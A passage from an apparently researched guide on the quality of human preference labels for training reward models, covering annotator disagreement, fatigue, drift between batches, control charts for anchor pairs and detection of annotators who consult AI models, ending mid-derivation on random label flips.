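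Disagreement is informative only if one can tell it from error, which most datasets don't allow because they have one label per pair. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers, then reviewed their own explanations and those of their colleagues. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 before the review, 0.50 after removing labels that annotators rejected on reviewing their own work, and 0.69 after colleagues had reviewed them too. The second increase is hard to interpret, because removing contested labels tends to raise agreement whatever their quality. But an annotator who withdraws a label after a second look has fairly clearly made a mistake.

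The main argument for treating disagreement as noise is that much of it disappears when people look again, as it did when OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries. An assistant usually has to give one answer anyway, and with enough labels, random mistakes on both sides should cancel out.

Differences in taste don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose 60% of one vendor's annotators prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and every annotator is consistent. The best-fitting reward margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of short answers. If the buyer moves to a vendor where the proportions are reversed, the margin becomes 0.41 in favour of long answers, although nobody at either firm has made a mistake. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of each workforce's taste.

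For a reward model with a single score, it seems best to treat disagreement as noise only if annotators don't repeat it when they label the same comparisons again. The remaining disagreement depends on whom the vendor hired, and the developer has to decide whether the assistant should follow those people's tastes.

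## Fatigue within a working session

Fatigue is a temporary decline in the care or accuracy of judgements that develops with time on task and eases with rest. It can make annotators contradict their own earlier choices. Boredom, deliberate minimum effort and learning can also change how fast and how well someone works over a session. A bored annotator has lost interest but could still judge carefully. Someone deliberately making the minimum effort has worked out how little care the buyer will accept and takes only that much.

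| | Speed during the session | Accuracy | After a rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Slower, or faster if the annotator starts skimming | Falls | Recovers |
| Boredom | Either | Falls | Recovers, perhaps more with a change of task |
| Minimum effort | Fast once the annotator knows what will pass | Low but steady | Stays the same |
| Learning | Faster | Rises, then levels off | Keeps most of the gain |

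The first row is ambiguous about speed because fatigue can make people slower or faster. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which fatigue slowed people's reactions and reduced their output. But an annotator who copes with tiredness by reading less will speed up.

### How tiredness could change a label

Comparing two long responses takes a lot of reading, and an annotator can skip most of it without anyone noticing. A tired annotator is usually thought to read the opening of each response and then rely on what is visible at a glance, such as which response is longer, has headings and lists, or is on the left. This is plausible, but the studies described below measured errors and disagreement, not what people read.

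If tired annotators take such shortcuts, agreement may not reveal it. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and annotators who read both responses pick the better one 84% of the time. Suppose also that by the third hour, each annotator skims a random half of the pairs and picks the longer response in those.

| | Reading every pair | Skimming half |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
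| Longer response chosen | 57% | 78% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 72% |

Accuracy falls by 12 points during a working session, but agreement hardly changes because annotators all take the same shortcut of choosing the longer response. How often they choose the longer response is therefore a much better warning sign of fatigue than agreement, and a buyer can calculate it without gold pairs.

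An annotator who starts choosing by position will produce long runs of choices on the same side of the screen. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes long runs of identical labels as a common symptom of annotation fatigue. But if the order of the responses is random, a careful annotator will also have a run of eight or more by chance in about half of all sessions of 200 pairs.

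Annotators may also slightly prefer responses in one position when fresh. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A buyer looking for fatigue should therefore check whether the difference grows during a session.

### Stable accuracy over months of work

Hata and colleagues found that crowd workers did not get worse over time, although the researchers had expected them to. The study analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

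| Work | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The median worker spent about 23 hours on the descriptions, 15 on the questions and 6 on the checks. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three percentage points on average.

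But "start" and "end" refer to a worker's whole time on the task, which often lasted weeks. A worker who fell from 90% to 80% in every session and recovered overnight would average about 85% in both the first week and the last. The study is therefore good evidence against a decline that builds up over weeks, but provides little evidence about changes between the first and fourth hours of a shift.

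Accuracy was also a lenient measure for the two writing tasks. A description counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it thought it was true, so a generic sentence could pass. Workers did become more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. Hata and colleagues classified about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions as satisficing.

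Early departures explain part of the stability. The workers in the table were a quarter of everyone who described images, but only about 5% of those who checked answers. The comparison follows the same people from start to finish, so departures cannot make a declining worker look stable, but the result leaves out anyone who tired of the work quickly and gave up. Those who stayed could also stop whenever they liked, and Hata and colleagues suggest that workers may have taken breaks or left when tired.

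Their follow-up experiment randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or lenient standard for getting paid, and either showed or hid their running score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. But when the standard was strict and the score visible, 200 of 267 workers stopped once their score fell below the threshold.

This is weaker evidence about fatigue than it looks. The strict standard allowed one mistake in the last 30 test questions, and a worker who answers 94% of questions correctly would fail it more than half the time by chance. Many of those who left were probably ordinary workers who didn't want to risk having their work rejected.

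An annotator on a fixed shift has less freedom to leave. Hata and colleagues cite a US Air Force report as finding that airmen's mental performance kept falling during long mandatory shifts, but that cumulative fatigue is not a major cause of lower quality. These findings could both be true if people recover between shifts, which would also explain the flat accuracy in the table.

Workers took three to five seconds to check each answer. A tired person can probably still see whether "the zebras have stripes" is true of a picture, but may miss a contradiction between the first and third paragraphs of a response. Hata and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their findings apply to more complex work.

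### Measurements within a session

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, measured how long annotators had been working without a break. About 90 people gave over a million answers to questions about street images, such as whether the object shown was on a bicycle. The researchers counted an answer as a minority report if it differed from the majority's or was "can't solve". They then modelled the log-odds of a minority report as:

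image effect + annotator effect − 0.61t + 0.19t² + adjustments for the question and the day

Here t is the number of hours since the annotator's last pause of more than ten minutes. For someone who starts the day with 5% minority reports, the model predicts about 3% after 1.5 hours, 5% again after 3.2 hours, and 9% after four hours, which looks like a warm-up followed by fatigue.

The exact times are doubtful. A quadratic curve can change direction only once, and it may fit poorly at the end if few people worked four hours without a pause. In a simpler version of the model, the low point moves from 1.1 to 2.3 hours when the minimum pause that counts as a break is raised from one minute to one hour. The million answers are also less independent than the model assumes, since one person's successive answers are related.

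In a second dataset, with 18 annotators and about 176,000 answers, Liao and colleagues found no significant effect of working time once they accounted for differences between images and annotators. Answers in both datasets took about one second each, so the tasks resemble comparing AI responses even less than Hata and colleagues' tasks do.

Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) studied annotation errors at Apple in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*. They used 42,611 expert-checked ratings from 751 annotators, who had graded how well individual search results matched queries for music, videos and apps. They trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong, using inputs that included each task's position in the session and the time since the session began.

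Time into the session and task position each contributed a little to the predictions. In the model for all three applications, time into the session had an importance (the average size of a feature's contribution to the predictions) of 0.034 and task position 0.018, compared with 0.153 for the annotator's error rate over the previous 28 days. For video search, time into the session reached 0.128, about the same as the annotator's qualification test score at 0.130.

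These figures don't show that errors increase during a session, because the averaging discards whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. Annotators who made most of their mistakes in the first ten minutes could produce the same importance score. The video result also comes from the smallest test set, with about 2,000 ratings. The study is better evidence that past accuracy predicts errors than that fatigue causes them.

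Henley and Piorkowski (2024) write in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators begin to show signs of fatigue after an hour. They make this remark in the conclusion and give no data to support it. Their study compared two labelling tools and did not measure accuracy over time. The ten participants labelled chatbot conversations in two 25-minute blocks during a session of about 75 minutes, so nobody labelled for a full hour, and everyone completed more labels in the second block than in the first. The remark is too weak a basis for a rule such as a compulsory break every hour.

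Learning may outweigh fatigue in short sessions. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. In their own analysis of tweets labelled by students, they left out the later labels of the students who labelled the most, to avoid the effects of fatigue, so their results can't show whether those labels were worse.

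### Fatigue in comparisons of AI responses

Almost no direct evidence exists on fatigue in pairwise labelling of AI responses. The only published figures seem to be from Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*. Of the fifteen annotators, five made plain two-way choices between responses, five compared them on a five-point scale, and five used sliders to record their support for and opposition to each response. Du reports "quality degradation" of 0.08 per hour for two-way choices, 0.06 for the five-point scale and 0.03 for the sliders.

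The account of the experiment doesn't define quality or give the length of the sessions. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy an hour, an annotator who started at 84% would be guessing at random after a little over four hours. That rate seems too steep to hold through a working day. With five people per method, one unusual annotator could also account for much of the difference between methods. The figure is a reason to test for fatigue, but it isn't reliable enough for a buyer to predict how fast labels will deteriorate.

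Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that taking mood and fatigue into account when assigning work reduced labelling errors among simulated annotators. The simulation can't show how much fatigue affects real annotators, because Mortágua assumed that it lowered performance by 2% or 4%. The result depends on fatigue having roughly that effect on real people.

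### Distress that many annotators share

Working conditions could affect labels through distress as well as tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained distress changes what annotators prefer. They expect distressed annotators to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. Distress could build up over a shift, as tiredness does, but it isn't strictly fatigue because it may outlast a night's sleep.

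They have no direct evidence that this happens. They rely mainly on reports about content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced repeated violent material, high volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Preference labelling can also involve prompts about abuse or self-harm, and the same vendor may move people between the two kinds of work, but how often either occurs is unknown.

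Whether distress makes annotators favour more validating responses is still a hypothesis, but if it does, averaging won't remove the bias. Suppose 20% of labels come from distressed annotators, and distress raises their chance of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, that response's share rises by three points, for instance from 50% to 53%. As with differences in taste, collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and a reward model can learn it as if it were a real preference.

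This is true even if each annotator becomes distressed independently of the others. Shared conditions cause a separate problem, which is that a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, where labels within a group have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The effective number of independent annotators is:

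1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

Good and bad moods that would cancel out among 1,000 unconnected people can therefore noticeably bias a single batch. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured it for preference labelling.

The hypothesis comes with five predictions:

1. Annotators' preference for unconditional validation rises with their exposure to distressing content.
2. Affected models give more of this validation on prompts about trauma or loneliness than on neutral ones.
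3. Models trained with different groups of annotators under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On prompts about distress, affected models validate much more than they redirect users towards help or solutions.
5. On prompts at the border between safety and support, affected models engage more and refuse less.

Only the first prediction is about labels; the others are about trained models, which may be warm because their developers wanted them to be. Testing the first requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which vendors and developers rarely publish. A buyer with those records could randomise when distressing prompts appear, then compare each annotator's choices on emotional pairs before and after those prompts. The hypothesis becomes less likely if labels stay stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

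### Why speed is a weak signal

Labelling software usually records how long each label takes, but faster work does not necessarily mean the annotator is tired. Hata and colleagues found that people who checked answers became about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on crowdsourced fact-checking, reports that people spent less time and made fewer searches on later statements. It attributes the fall in searches to "fatigue, boredom, or learning effects", which include most of the explanations in the table at the start of this section.

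Differences in speed between annotators are also hard to interpret. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators corrected AI-generated suggestions, the correlation between time spent and accuracy was below 0.04. Another analysis in the same study divided annotators into four groups by time spent and found that slower groups were more accurate but also made more unnecessary corrections.

Speed is more useful for catching labels made too quickly for the annotator to have read both responses. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs 2.4 minutes to read two 300-word responses, so a choice made in ten seconds can't be based on a full reading. It may still be right, since one response may have an obvious error in its first sentence. A series of ten-second labels on long responses of similar quality is a good reason to check the annotator's work, but not to reject it automatically.

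### How to test for fatigue

A sound test for fatigue randomises the order of pairs separately for each annotator. Otherwise, a difficult set of prompts at the end of the queue will look like fatigue. *SIPO* (2025) had annotators compare 200 pairs of images, with breaks as needed, and discarded responses from people who chose the same side almost every time. It randomised the order of pairs for each group of annotators rather than each person, so everyone in a group would still see the same hard pairs at the same point.

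Gold pairs should appear throughout the session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, a buyer needs about 430 gold labels from the start of sessions and 430 from the end. Thirty annotators who each label five gold pairs in the first hour and five in the last would produce enough in three sessions.

The choice of gold pairs matters as much as the number. In the earlier example, skimming half the pairs raises an annotator's accuracy from 84% to 92% where the longer response is better, and lowers it from 84% to 42% where the shorter one is better. If the longer response were better in most gold pairs, tired annotators would therefore appear to improve. In at least half of the gold pairs, the better response should be the shorter or more plainly formatted one.

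Buyers should compare each annotator's later labels with that annotator's earlier ones, because the people still labelling in the third hour may not be typical of those who started. Suppose one annotator starts at 90% accuracy and falls to 86% by the third hour, while another starts at 75% and leaves after the first. Average accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86%, even though the only annotator still working has become less accurate.

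Hidden repeats can also help detect fatigue, but they need a baseline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so an annotator who repeats 70% of their morning choices in the afternoon isn't necessarily tired. A fairer test is to show some morning pairs again that afternoon and others the next morning. If tiredness matters, people should match their original choices less often in the afternoon than the next morning, even though less time has passed.

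*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, shows how to check labels over time. Two annotators labelled examples in random order, with "annoying" as one possible label. They kept 61 and 67 of their labels on 80 hidden repeats. One annotator used "annoying" at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other used it more often as the work went on, but the increase was a jump between two batches labelled on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. A single trend line through all the labels could have made this look like gradual fatigue. (A steady rate doesn't guarantee steady accuracy, since mistakes in both directions can cancel out.)

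The buyer can test whether fatigue is causing a decline by scheduling breaks at random times. Breaks that annotators choose are less informative, because people may take them when they are already struggling. If accuracy recovers after a random break, the likely cause is fatigue or boredom. Giving some annotators a different task instead of a rest can help tell the two apart. If accuracy stays low, the annotator may have decided to do less work or adopted a different standard, and longer breaks are unlikely to help.

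## Drift between batches

Drift is a lasting change between batches in the standard that annotators apply. Unlike fatigue, it doesn't go away with rest.

Agreement is a poor measure of drift. It falls if half the annotators come to favour casual answers and the rest don't. But if all of them come to favour casual answers, agreement may not change, even though the labels in the ninth batch reflect a different preference from those in the third.

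### Three changes that look like drift

A buyer comparing two batches can easily mistake harder pairs, new instructions or new staff for drift. The best way to tell drift from these other changes is to compare how annotators who worked on both batches labelled the same anchor pairs each time.

| What changed | Continuing annotators on anchor pairs | Labels on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harder pairs | No change | Agreement falls |
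| New instructions | Change from the date of the revision, mainly on pairs it covers | Change in the same direction |
| Workforce | No change | Averages move towards the newcomers' tastes |
| Drift | Change under the same instructions | Change in the same direction |

New annotators can shift a batch's labels even when no annotator's preferences have changed. If existing annotators choose the longer response 55% of the time and newcomers choose it 65% of the time, replacing half the team raises the overall rate to 60%. New instructions are meant to change the labels, but they may also mean that the old reference answers are wrong for some anchor pairs. The buyer then needs new reference answers for those pairs before comparing batches again.

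When a developer keeps collecting labels on an improving assistant, as Meta did for Llama 2, the most likely explanation for a fall in agreement is that the pairs have become harder. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and their standard never changes. When the better response leads by a margin of 2, they choose it 88% of the time, and two annotators agree on 79% of pairs. If a newer version of the assistant narrows the typical margin to 1, they choose the better response 73% of the time and agree on 61% of pairs. Kappa falls from 0.58 to 0.21, and the narrower margin also lowers the ICC.

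The choice of material affects agreement in real projects too. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, asked crowd workers whether the host of a news interview had paraphrased the guest. Alpha was 0.32 for a set roughly balanced between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, 0.23 for a random sample and 0.19 for a set chosen to contain many likely paraphrases. Individual workers matched the majority almost equally often in the balanced and random sets (71% and 72%). Alpha was probably lower for the random sample because only 13 of its 100 items were paraphrases, which raised the agreement expected by chance. If these had been three successive batches, someone could easily have concluded that the annotators were getting worse.

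### Three students and seven batches of tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* documents falling agreement in unusual detail. Three undergraduates, all native Setswana speakers, labelled Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements, and then labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

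*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a kappa of 0.92 for the first batch of tweets, 0.82 for the fourth, 0.64 for the fifth and 0.60 for the seventh. Kappa for all the tweets together was still 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers used. An average over a whole project can therefore look good long after agreement in the latest batches has fallen. The paper recommends publishing kappa for each batch.

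These values are Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. With five options, the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 means agreement dropped from about 94% to 68%. Because the students rarely used two of the five labels, Randolph's kappa is higher than Fleiss' kappa, which would be about 0.70 for the whole dataset.

The researchers tested several explanations. The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last of the three labels on a tweet:

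| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Speed did not predict agreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when kappa was stable, and kappa fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

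The average run of identical labels was 1.4 to 1.5 labels long in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was statistically significant for two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

Longer runs could also come from a change in how often the students used each label. If labels in a sequence are independent, the average run length is one divided by the probability that two random labels differ. This is about 1.6 for the dataset's overall mix of labels, and 1.85 for an annotator who labels 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive. A student who had drifted towards "neutral", or had received a batch with more neutral tweets, would therefore produce longer runs even while reading every tweet carefully.

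The study suggests an alert when the average run exceeds 1.8. This threshold is too low for preference labels with two options in random order, where a careful annotator's average run is about 2, and usually between 1.84 and 2.19 over 500 labels.

### Did the delay cause the disagreement?

The researchers suggest that students who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend that all annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or even label the same items together in live sessions.

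Long gaps between labels coincided with late batches and heavy coursework, so any of the three could account for the decline in agreement. The average gap between the first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The fifth batch overlapped with a period of tests and deadlines at the university, and the seventh ran towards the end of the semester. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would better test whether delay lowers agreement.

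Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. This drop is also hard to explain by shared energy or drifting standards, since people's energy and standards presumably don't change much in half an hour.

The number of nearly simultaneous labels is also suspicious. If one person takes 15 seconds per tweet and another takes 10% longer, they are a minute apart after 40 tweets, so three people working separately should produce many gaps between one minute and an hour. The data has only 120 such gaps, compared with 901 under a minute. The students may have discussed the tweets together or copied from each other, although the study describes their work as independent. The timestamps are public, so someone could check whether one student usually labelled first.

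If the students shared answers, the early batches were less reliable than they looked. Without the 901 tweets, overall kappa falls from 0.76 to 0.68. Most of these tweets probably came from the early batches, where gaps were shortest, so some of the apparent decline may have occurred only because the students stopped working together. In that case, live sessions would raise kappa mainly by making the labels less independent.

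The later batches may also have contained harder tweets. Agreement hardly varied with tweet length or with the confidence score from the language-identification software, but neither measures irony, which the researchers give as one reason negative and neutral tweets are hard to tell apart. Most disagreements were between those two labels. The study is inconsistent about whether this confusion grew in later batches or disagreement rose across all labels. Growing confusion between the two labels would suggest that one student's definition of "negative" had changed, whereas a general rise would fit carelessness better.

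Even a clear causal result would apply only loosely to preference labels, because only three people took part and labelling a short tweet takes far less reading than comparing two long responses. The study is still good evidence that agreement can fall substantially within ten weeks, and that neither a high overall kappa nor a steady working speed rules this out.

### Rater drift in examinations

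Examination boards have dealt with drift for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on whether someone marked the essay on Monday or Friday. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, describes models that estimate how strict each rater is in each period. For two neighbouring scores, the model is:

ln(P(higher) / P(lower)) = 1.7 × (ability − severity of this rater in this period − difficulty of the step)

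When annotators compare two responses, strictness mostly cancels out. What can drift is how much each feature counts. For length, an equivalent model would be:

ln(P(longer) / P(shorter)) = quality lead of the longer response + this annotator's taste for length in this batch

Estimating a separate severity for every annotator in every batch takes many labels. Uto's model reduces this problem by assuming that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to their severity in the previous one. Earlier studies support this assumption, because they found that severity tends to change gradually in raters who drift. The model also estimates how much each rater tends to move between periods, which helps distinguish drifting raters from stable ones.

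Raters can drift in different ways. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring progressed, while others changed how they used the points on the scale. A buyer who monitors only the average across annotators could miss both kinds of change, particularly if annotators drift in opposite directions.

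Changes in accuracy may be especially hard to detect. In simulations for *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford could identify raters who had moved towards the middle or the ends of the scale if the effect was at least moderate. They had a better than 50% chance of detecting practice or fatigue only when the effect was very large.

Examination boards often have this year's raters rescore a sample of last year's responses, much as a buyer would use anchor pairs. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) shows that the choice of sample can change kappa even if the scoring stays the same. In its example, a response that originally scored 1 has a 90% chance of scoring 1 again, and a response that scored 0 has a 60% chance of scoring 0 again.

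| Share of sample that originally scored 1 | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% (as in the original data) | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

Agreement and kappa move in opposite directions, so McClellan and colleagues recommend comparing the chance that an item gets the same score again separately for each original score. For preference labels, one could group anchor pairs by how clear the original vote was and track each group separately.

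If a buyer picks anchor pairs because the first annotators all agreed on them, agreement on those pairs will fall in the next batch, since part of the unanimity was luck. The baseline should come from new labels collected after the anchor pairs are chosen.

The usual response to drift is recalibration, which means showing annotators where their labels differ from the standard and asking them to adjust. This may not work. *“On the same page”?*, a study of family doctors who examine medical students, found no evidence that feedback on their marking made the examiners more alike in severity. They were also worse at estimating their own severity afterwards. Fewer examiners had extreme averages after the feedback, but the researchers weren't sure this was meaningful. Buyers can test recalibration by giving feedback to a random half of the annotators and comparing both halves on anchor pairs that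 the feedback didn't mention.

### A control chart for anchor pairs

Factories use control charts to tell ordinary variation from a real change in a production process. Omar applied them to examination scoring in *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings*.

Suppose a buyer has 100 anchor pairs, each with a reference answer from the majority of several annotators. In every batch, each anchor pair gets one new label. In a period with no known problems, the new labels match the reference 75% of the time. The usual limits for a proportion, as University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives them, are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

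p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the limits are about 62% and 88%. A batch with 70% matches is within ordinary variation, but the buyer should find out why if a batch has 60%, which is below the lower limit.

The formula is valid only if the 100 labels are independent. If five annotators label 20 anchor pairs each, and the intraclass correlation of matches within annotators is just 0.05, the standard error rises to 6.0 points and the lower limit drops to 57%. Spreading the anchor pairs over many annotators reduces this problem. The baseline is uncertain too, and a buyer who estimates it from a single earlier batch of 100 labels will get too many false alarms.

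### Drift that stays within the limits

Three-sigma limits are wide to keep false alarms rare. If the true match rate falls from 75% to 70%, each batch has only about a 4% chance of crossing the lower limit, and the chance of at least one alarm over the six weekly batches of a typical purchase is about one in five. If the rate falls to 65%, those chances rise to about 27% and 84%. A buyer would need about 675 anchor pairs in a batch to have a 50% chance of catching a five-point fall from that batch alone.

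Gradual change is even harder to detect. If the match rate drops by one point per batch, it will be 69% after six batches, still well above the limit. A buyer who recalculates the baseline from recent batches makes the problem worse, because the limits then fall with the match rate.

Adding up the shortfalls from a fixed baseline helps a little. In this example they total 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 points, with a standard error of 10.6, so the evidence for drift is about two standard errors. Another option is a run rule, such as raising an alarm when seven batches in a row are below the baseline. NCSS's *P Charts* notes that such rules help to find smaller shifts but also produce more false alarms. With weekly batches, a seven-batch rule also could not trigger within a six-week purchase.

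The overall match rate can stay the same even when annotators' preferences change a lot. Suppose the longer response is the reference answer in 60 of the 100 anchor pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. If annotators start to favour longer responses more, their match rate might rise from 75% to 83% on the 60 pairs and fall from 75% to 63% on the 40. The overall rate would still be 75%. Plotting the match rate for each group separately, along with how often annotators choose the longer response, would show the change.

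Annotators may remember anchor pairs. If they recognise 40% of them and repeat their old answers, a fall from 75% to 65% on unfamiliar pairs appears on the chart as a fall to 69%. They may also take more care with a familiar pair because they guess it is a test. The buyer can reduce both effects by replacing some anchor pairs in every batch and giving the old ones to people who haven't seen them.

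Anchor pairs become less relevant as they age. Responses from last year's assistant may contain obvious mistakes that the current one rarely makes. Annotators could keep labelling those pairs correctly while applying a different standard to the closer choices they now see, so some anchor pairs should come from recent batches.

### When annotators consult an AI model

A rise in agreement can be as much a warning sign as a fall. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, so two of them agree on 73% of pairs. Then one AI model starts producing half the labels. It is right 80% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same pair. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, agreement rises to 78%. The formula that converts agreement to accuracy now gives 88%, although true accuracy has fallen from 84% to 82%.

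Labels from an AI model, even a very accurate one, would be less valid if the buyer wanted to know what people prefer. The reward model would learn the AI model's preferences, and the buyer could have got those labels much more cheaply by using the AI model directly.

Some people who train AI systems use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time" and that many in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using it after finding no joy in the work. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, but this evidence doesn't show what share of them use AI.

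Under the internal rules Cox obtained, reviewers should look for an overall pattern, should not use AI detection software because it is unreliable, and should not tell suspected workers what gave them away. The warning signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Most of these apply only to written work, and someone who asks a chatbot which response is better and then clicks on that response leaves no text to inspect.

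A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices lower agreement, so they are easier to find than answers copied from AI.

The only estimates of how many workers use AI are old and come from writing tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used AI to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, such as by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. The AI-assisted summaries were good but unusually similar to one another.

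Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with direct experience, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share was higher (60%) among those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't show what share of workers used AI. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

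Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often annotators use chatbots for preference comparisons. Clicking on a response takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators are less tempted to use a chatbot. But reading two long responses takes a lot of effort, and a chatbot can do it in seconds.

Experiments show that AI suggestions provided by an employer can strongly influence annotators. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels overlapped with an AI model's by 43.9% when they worked alone and by 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 410 crowd workers labelled themes in community conversations. Workers often adopted the AI model's suggestions, which significantly changed how often they used each label. They also felt more confident, but were no faster.

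Ordinary quality checks wouldn't have revealed this influence. Workers failed 11.6% of the questions that tested basic understanding, and Schroeder and colleagues found no significant difference between those with and without suggestions. Almost everyone had agreed on the answers to these questions in an earlier exercise. Gold pairs with an obvious answer have the same weakness, because an AI model will usually get them right.

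AI can still help annotators notice things they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, showed annotators the model's output only after they had recorded their own judgement. For most categories, over 90% of the original labels annotators applied were correct, but they often missed about half the cases, and the model found some of those. A preference project could record the annotator's choice, then show an AI model's list of factual errors, and store any revised choice separately.

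A buyer who suspects that annotators are consulting AI can run several popular models on the overlap set and compare their choices with each annotator's. High agreement with a model is weak evidence of AI use, because careful people and good models often choose the same response. A sudden rise in one annotator's agreement with a particular model is more suspicious, especially on questions of taste where other annotators are divided. AI judges can also favour responses in one position, so an annotator who copies their answers may start to favour the same side of the screen.

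Some employers monitor workers directly. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, summarising interviews by *New Scientist*, describes a former AI trainer whose job was to catch colleagues using chatbots. Software took screenshots at random times, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. Screenshots can catch chatbot use that can't be detected from the labels, but they are intrusive and won't catch anyone who uses a chatbot on their phone.

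## What wrong labels do to a reward model

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to the features of the responses, so they mostly cancel out and leave the reward model less confident. Systematic errors favour some feature, such as length, so they add up and bias the reward model towards that feature.

### Random flips shrink the reward margin

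Suppose annotators would choose response A over response B with probability P, but a random fraction e of their labels flip, for instance through misclicks. A label in favour of A is then either a choice of A that didn't flip, with probability (1 − e)P, or a choice of B that did, with probability e(1 − P). Adding the two gives:

P(label favours A) = e + (1 − 2e)P

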